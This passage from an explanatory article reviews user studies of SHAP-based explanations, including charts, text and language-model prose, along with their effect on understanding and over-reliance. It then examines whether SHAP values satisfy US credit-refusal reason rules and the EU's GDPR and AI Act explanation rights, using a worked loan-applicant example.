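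The study used fictional patients and QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts. Half also saw Occlusion-1 charts, and the other half saw the Occlusion-1 results as a list of phrases, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)". All participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

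| Felt understanding | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The public rated charts of SHAP and the simpler method, Occlusion-1, about the same, but putting Occlusion-1 into words raised its rating by about a point. Format therefore seems to have mattered more than content. The students' results are less clear. They rated both versions of Occlusion-1 above the SHAP chart, but only the difference for text was statistically significant. For trust, only the Occlusion-1 chart scored clearly higher than the SHAP chart.

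Rago and colleagues didn't show participants SHAP values in words, because they couldn't see how to describe an average over many combinations both briefly and fairly. The sentence for the loan applicant avoids this problem by leaving out the averaging, so a loan officer may still wonder where the 16 comes from.

Participants also had to pick the right description of the percentages from four options. A note above each explanation had already told them how to read it. The students chose correctly about 39% of the time for Occlusion-1, which is better than guessing, but did no better than guessing for SHAP. The public did no better than guessing for either method. A bank that adds a careful note to its charts can't assume that officers will understand it.

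Occlusion-1 phrases are easy to write, but they can also mislead. One of the invented patients has a 31.9% risk of cancer. According to the text, five of her features each increased this risk, by amounts that add up to about 111 percentage points. Each amount shows what changing one feature would do, but the amounts aren't shares of the risk because they count joint effects more than once, as the loan applicant's drops do.

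A workplace survey also found a preference for text. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 23 people at a car manufacturer about a system that suggests how much the company should contribute to a customer's repair costs as goodwill. Participants included staff who assess the requests, developers, managers and auditors. About half of all participants, and nearly two thirds of the assessors, chose a text design as their favourite of four.

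The researchers had not expected this, because the text only ranked the features and didn't show how much each contributed. A ranking may be enough for someone who mainly wants to know what to look at in a file. The typical respondent also agreed that they would follow the system's suggestion because of the explanation. That is good only when the suggestion is right, and the researchers warn of over-reliance.

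### Context and exploration

Bar charts of SHAP values or importance weights don't explain why a feature matters or how unusual a person's value is. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and nurses suggested putting the normal range beside each measurement. Similar context could help a loan officer, since "high debt" means little without knowing what other borrowers owe.

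Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of context and exploration in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*. Eighty volunteers with little knowledge of AI or insurance advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. The basic screen had a card for each feature, showing its SHAP value as an effect on the price. Each volunteer used one of four versions, which were the basic screen alone or with context, exploration or both added.

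The version with context added three things:

- an introduction to how the system sets prices and how to read the cards
- a note on each card, written by an insurance specialist, about why the feature can affect the price
- a card stating that the model doesn't use the customer's gender

The version with exploration let people sort the cards, for instance to put the features Marianne could change at the top. They could also open a second page to see what the price would be if a feature had another value, such as a different model of car.

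| Version | Right answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cards | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Adding context and adding exploration each made people more satisfied. Context also raised the test score by a little over one question on average, though the gain just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exploration didn't raise the score at all. The version with both additions was the most popular, but people answered slightly more questions correctly with context alone.

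The test may have put exploration at a disadvantage. Its questions covered which features affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for someone else, while the second page shows what the price would be if something changed. As Bove and colleagues point out, an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues found the reverse pattern. People who could change a model's inputs understood it better but were no more satisfied, and they spent longer on it.

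In the loan applicant's case, letting the officer change the inputs has a clear advantage that neither study measured. If the officer sets the missed payments to zero, they see a score of 18% instead of having to guess it from the +16. The control shows only how the model would score the changed inputs, so it needs a warning that a lower score isn't proof of a lower risk.

### Following advice more closely

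In medicine, context can mean a clinical interpretation of the SHAP values. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a trial published in npj Digital Medicine, tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients before and after seeing a system's advice, which came as the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The clinicians worked through six cases for each form of advice, and the order of the forms varied between them.

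The main measure was weight of advice, which shows how far people move from their own first answer towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant's risk is 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The officer has moved 10 of the possible 20 percentage points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

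| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all clinicians (approximate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Senior (faculty) doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score, 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The clinicians followed the advice most closely when it came with a clinical explanation. The increase was largest among senior doctors, who had given the least weight to the result alone. It was much smaller in the surgical departments, where the average rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians rated their confidence in using the system at an average of 2.75 out of 5 with the result alone, 3.30 with SHAP and 3.49 with the clinical explanation.

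These figures don't show whether the clinicians' decisions improved, because weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. Suppose the loan officer's first estimate of 20% was correct and the model's estimate was 40%. With a weight of 0.5, the officer ends up at 30%. A more convincing explanation that raises the weight to 0.7 makes the officer's final estimate less accurate, at 34%.

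Other studies of doctors have found that explanations hardly affect how closely they follow advice. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients. After seeing a system's estimate, the physicians moved their own estimates a median of 4 percentage points closer to it. The weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between systems with and without explanations.

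*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports a similar result for 86 intensive-care doctors who chose doses of two drugs. An AI system's suggested doses strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation didn't increase that influence. Doctors who called the explanation useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it, so asking staff whether an explanation affects their decisions is a poor way to measure its effect.

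A plausible reason for the larger effect in the blood-product trial is that doctors could weigh the clinical explanation against their own knowledge, which they cannot do with a list of features. But doctors in that condition also had more to read, and the trial did not include a comparison text of similar length without clinical content.

### Prose from a language model

Specialists can't write a clinical interpretation for every case, so developers increasingly ask language models to do it. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) describe software that sends ChatGPT SHAP values and charts, along with plain names and meanings for the features and some background on the task. They tested it on a model that predicts liver disease, asking five lay readers and two doctors to rate from 1 to 5 how understandable the explanations were.

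The lay readers rated SHAP charts alone 1.55 on average. A general explanation from ChatGPT raised this to 2.64, and one with added context to 3.28. The doctors' ratings for the same three versions were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. Lay readers' ratings rose more, but their highest only about matched the doctors' rating of the charts alone. The doctors said they could already read the charts and wanted the text kept short. Seven people are too few to support firm conclusions, and nobody tested what they had understood.

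ChatGPT wrote the text for the experiment, and in early trials it sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient. On the loan applicant's chart, that would mean mixing up the 10% and the 40%. Dwiyanti and colleagues now define both terms in their instructions to the model.

Another problem in their published example is that readers cannot tell the SHAP result from what ChatGPT added. The text says that a patient's high level of one enzyme may point to liver or bile-duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The SHAP value shows only that the enzyme reading raised the prediction. The remark about alcohol came from ChatGPT's general knowledge. A paragraph about the loan applicant could similarly suggest that she is careless with money, which would be unfair if the missed payments were another lender's mistake.

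A much larger experiment confirms that people like such text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts, two of them based on SHAP, with and without text from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain held for all seven charts and was largest for people with the least experience with such explanations.

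These results are again ratings, and the text did more than explain the charts. The language model had instructions to end with how the explanation helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy from the original studies. The text for a heatmap of a circuit board, for example, included the gains in the Siemens factory experiment. Part of the extra trust may have come from reading that the tool works.

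There is some evidence that generated text also improves tested understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* summarises a study by Martens and colleagues in which 93% of general users found stories based on SHAP values more convincing than the values alone. Users' measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but their agreement with its decision did not change.

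Specialists often want charts and text together. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of a system that analyses clinical language, experts rated charts of symptoms with a short written summary as the easiest to interpret, ahead of standard SHAP charts of individual words. The most common theme in their comments was a preference for graphs with text, followed by a preference for concise formats such as bullet points.

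### Leaving out the SHAP values

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the raw values from the text. Their paper, *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, describes a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. Software recommends the pressure and speed of the rolls, a version of SHAP divides each change in the settings among its causes, and a language model writes the explanation for the operator.

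Three specialists gave informal feedback on early versions. They skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation. The section on SHAP values meant little to people who didn't know the method. The specialists also preferred round numbers and familiar scales, such as "165 bar" instead of "166.8 bar", and speed as a percentage of the maximum.

The revised text starts with a one-sentence summary. In one example, the software recommends lowering the pressure from 125 to 122 bar because the operator wants less output and a slightly coarser product. The text then attributes a reduction of about 3.5 bar to the coarser product and an increase of about 0.5 bar to coarser incoming ore.

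The text still gives the contributions, but in a unit that operators use every day. It also compares the new settings with the previous ones, so operators already know the reference. Loan officers have no such natural starting point, so the bank has to state one. A version for the applicant in the same style might begin: "Estimated risk 40%, compared with 10% for a typical approved applicant, mainly because of missed payments and high debt." The figures for each feature could follow for officers who want them.

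Darm and colleagues plan a formal user study. So far, they have feedback from three experts on readability, but nobody has tested whether operators notice bad recommendations more often with the new text.

### Fluent text about bad data

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found almost no practical benefit from turning SHAP values into prose, although such prose had scored highly in earlier work for being plausible, coherent and easy to follow. They used a model that predicts a household's electricity use for the coming week and had language models explain its SHAP values in prose. They collected 2,730 judgments on five tasks, with and without the text.

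The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two language models that had written the text, standing in for non-specialist readers.

| Task | Right without text | Right with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the test with mismatched text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict what happens when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new case after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
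| Recognise a reliable prediction | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable prediction | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The last two rows come from the same task. None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

The mismatched text was an explanation written for a different week, which served as a placebo because it looked like an explanation but had nothing to do with the case. The judges were right 45.8% of the time with it, about as often as with the real text or none. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without text, 3.95 with the real text and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. The averages are consistent with this, but the increase from the placebo is small and falls just short of statistical significance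 (p = 0.051). In the first task, too, the text did not significantly increase confidence once the judges had the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures.

The clearest result is that the judges recognised only 15% of the unreliable predictions with the text, compared with 30% without it. The researchers had created these predictions by altering the records of past electricity use so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high, which meant the model's predictions no longer matched the household's real use. The SHAP values correctly showed how the model had reached these predictions, and the text presented them as if they made sense. With the text, the judges also became slightly more likely to accept the reliable predictions, so it seems to have made them more willing to answer "reliable" in general.

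The same thing could happen at the bank. If a fault in the data multiplied the applicant's debt by ten, the bar for debt would accurately show how the model used the wrong figure. A fluent paragraph about her "very high level of borrowing" might make the officer less likely to check the figure.

It's hard to know how far these results apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent writing would sway people even more easily. But the judges could already read a table of SHAP values, so a prose version gave them little new information, whereas a loan officer who can't read the table might gain a good deal from it. Both models were also fairly old by the time of the study, and a newer one might detect that a winter week looked like summer.

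*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports an experiment in which 320 people predicted people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, with the help of a language model. When the model added a neutral explanation, participants followed its predictions more often but were no more accurate, and much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. More persuasive wording didn't help either, and the most extreme version slowed people down. These results support the worry about reliance, but they only partly match the loan officer's situation, because the explanations justified the language model's own predictions and didn't describe SHAP values.

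Lukassen and colleagues suggest keeping warnings about unusual data separate from the prose and showing them first. On the loan officer's screen, a line such as "This debt figure is higher than any in the bank's past records" would come before the explanation of the score. Ordinary software can produce that line by comparing the figure with past cases, so the warning doesn't depend on a language model to flag the figure.

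## Do SHAP values meet a legal duty to give reasons?

A bank that refuses the applicant may have to tell her why, and the bars of +16, +10 and +4 are an obvious source of reasons. American law requires the lender to give a short list of accurate reasons but lets it choose how to find them. SHAP values can help, but the accuracy of the list depends on choices that aren't specified in the SHAP formula. EU law requires an explanation of how the decision came about, and a ranked list of reasons is only part of that explanation.

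### The American rule

Since 1976 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Congress wanted this requirement to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to state the specific "principal reasons" for the refusal, so they can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low.

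The official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field. It adds several conditions:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant can't see its connection with credit, such as the age of a car.
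- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and the loan officer then refuses her because of something in the file, SHAP values can't supply the reason. If her score is borderline and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both the model and the review. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must mention the bankruptcy, even if its SHAP value is small.

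Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "principal reason". The interpretation gives two example methods from the 1980s. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, which is calculated from applicants who only just passed in one method and from all applicants in the other. A lender may also use any method that gives substantially similar results.

These examples rely on each factor having its own score, as in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. For a scorecard, SHAP values give the same answer as the example methods, because a factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average. But a model in which missed payments and debt interact has no separate score for each, so it is unclear what "substantially similar" would mean.

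### From bars to printed reasons

The Wells Fargo procedure mentioned earlier comes from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair and colleagues, 2022). The lender groups related features, computes each group's Shapley value, ranks the groups and keeps the top few. It then has to put these groups into words, often with standard phrases.

| Step | What the lender chooses | How the stated reason can go wrong |
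|---|---|---|
| Compute | The reference and the value function | The comparison hides a factor that led to the refusal |
| Group | Which features form one reason | The group's name doesn't show which feature was the problem |
| Rank | How to order the groups | A factor that could have reversed the refusal ranks low |
| Keep the top few | How many reasons to list | A principal reason misses the cut, or a trivial one fills the last place |
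| Put into words | A phrase for each reason | The nearest standard phrase describes something else |

Nair and colleagues allow several references, though their illustration uses a favourable profile with each feature at its 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. Such a reference fits the first example method, but it can hide reasons too.

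Suppose the bank refuses applicants who score 25% or more. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, the approved applicants closest to the threshold are the ten who score 18%. Like the refused applicant, they have high debt and a new account. At another bank with the same model, the closest approved applicants might score 24% and have a new account and missed payments.

| Reference | M | D | N |
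|---|---|---|---|
| Typical approved applicant | +16 | +10 | +4 |
| All 100 applicants | +15 | +8 | +3.2 |
| Approved applicants closest to the threshold | +22 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, at the other bank | 0 | +16 | 0 |

Notices based on the last two rows would have no reason in common. The applicant was refused only because she had both missed payments and high debt, so each notice would also leave out a factor without which she would have got the loan. A reference group with both kinds of borderline applicant would reduce this problem. With equal numbers of each, the bars would be +11 for missed payments and +8 for debt.

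Grouping variables can make a reason vague. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a long bar for revolving credit, such as credit cards, could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. Each would need different wording on the notice.

Ranking by Shapley value can give a low rank to factors that act in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the credit checks. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either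 listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Lenders could instead rank factors by how much the score would improve if each changed alone. But if a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one doesn't remove the penalty, so this ranking would attribute it to neither factor.

A lender can rank the factors correctly and still word a reason inaccurately. One of the regulation's standard phrases is "poor credit performance with us". A bank that used it for the applicant's missed payments would be wrong, because any payments she missed were with another lender. According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which contains the sample forms, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

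### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) states that the law doesn't permit lenders to use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. SHAP explains a model's output after the fact. In a note, the CFPB added that explanations of this kind only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them.

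The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers how lenders word the reasons they give. If a lender uses a model and refuses an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

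The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were policy statements and created no duties of their own. The Act, the notice requirements in Regulation B and the official interpretation still apply in late 2026. The regulation also contains some of what the circulars said, including the rule that a lender may not just tick the closest reason on the sample form.

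The CFPB has since changed Regulation B in other ways. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The best known ends liability under the regulation for policies that are discriminatory in effect but not in intent. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the new rule left the notice requirements in place.

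A lender that can't identify its real reasons therefore still seems to be breaking the law, because it can't describe them accurately. But the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse is gone, along with its examples of wording that would not comply.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading EU case began when an Austrian phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The customer, known as CK, asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but neither explained why she had been refused.

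An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that CK get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated with the same rule over one year, so she could check the information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the claimant, CK, had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

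The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU didn't require it.

A company can't refuse to explain merely because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

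The judgment doesn't mention SHAP. Compared with what it asks for, the loan applicant's three bars fall short in several ways:

| What the CJEU described | What the bars provide |
|---|---|
| Which personal data the company used | Part of the answer, since a feature on which she matches the reference has no bar |
| The procedure and principles applied | No threshold, and no sign that missed payments and debt interact |
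| A concise and intelligible form | A short list, though "+16" needs explaining |
| How different data would have changed the result (a suggestion) | No answer, since without missed payments her score would fall by 22 points and not 16 |

The bank could write a better explanation from numbers it already has: "Our model estimated your chance of default at 40%, and we refuse applications at 25% or above. With no missed payments, the estimate would have been 18%. With low debt, it would have been 24%. We would have approved you in either case. An older account alone would have lowered it only to 36%." The four estimates are among the eight scores used to calculate the bars. The bank may need to run a larger model a few extra times to get them.

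This GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. A refusal may fall outside the rule if a loan officer really weighs the whole file, but probably not if the officer nearly always follows the score.

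### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, which doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, so a refusal by a loan officer who relied on the score could qualify.

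SHAP values do not show what role the system played in the decision. The applicant would need to know whether the score determined the decision, whether the officer could have overruled it and what else the officer considered. The bars could help describe the main elements of the decision if the officer relied mostly on the score.

On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned, but the starting date is not entirely clear. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, and those for credit assessment and other Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the changes, confirms that the provisions not postponed apply from 2 August 2026.

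A lender could argue that Article 86 has little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed sections. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank's existing credit model from Article 86 for years. Courts may read the provisions differently. The GDPR right doesn't depend on when the postponed rules start.

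### Are ranked contributions good enough?

Part of the case for using SHAP values is that the American rules are flexible. Nair and colleagues note that the rules don't prescribe a form of explanation, as long as it is clear and well supported. Their version of the SHAP calculation only requires running the model repeatedly, so a lender can apply it to any model. The regulator, the CFPB, also thought the rules could accommodate AI. Its early blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, gave two reasons: lenders need not explain how a factor counted against an applicant, and they can write reasons that aren't on the sample form.

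The same post left open how to identify principal reasons in complex models, how accurate explanation methods are, and how to word the reasons so that consumers understand them. The CFPB later added a note to the post, calling it incomplete and referring readers to the 2022 circular. That circular has now been withdrawn too, so lenders have little official guidance on these questions.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish a principal reason, which justifies the decision by identifying what counted against the applicant, from a counterfactual, which is meant to help the applicant get a different decision. An explanation that covers only what is easiest to change could conceal that a refusal depended largely on race. Advice to reduce her debt would be useful to the loan applicant, but she also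 needs to know that the missed payments counted against her, because the record of them may be wrong.

A list of principal reasons has the opposite weakness, because it may not tell people what to do. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more. Someone whose notice says "length of employment" can't tell whether theirs was too short or too long. Even a notice that says "income" leaves open what to do, because waiting for a raise also lengthens the person's time in the job, while moving to a better-paid job resets it to zero and may lead to another refusal. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports a similar criticism from analysts who find that refusal notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly.

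Barocas and colleagues also worry about the power a partial explanation gives the lender. A bank could try several defensible combinations of reference and grouping and keep the one that produced the least embarrassing notice. The applicant couldn't detect this from the notice, which doesn't have to state the reference. A regulator could limit the problem by requiring lenders to choose the reference and grouping in advance and record them.

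SHAP values are a reasonable way to shortlist reasons for an American notice, but a lender should test the list before sending it. The lender can change one factor at a time to an acceptable value, run the model again and see whether the refusal would stand. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, this test would show how much the credit-use figure mattered. To find a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, the lender would have to change both at once.
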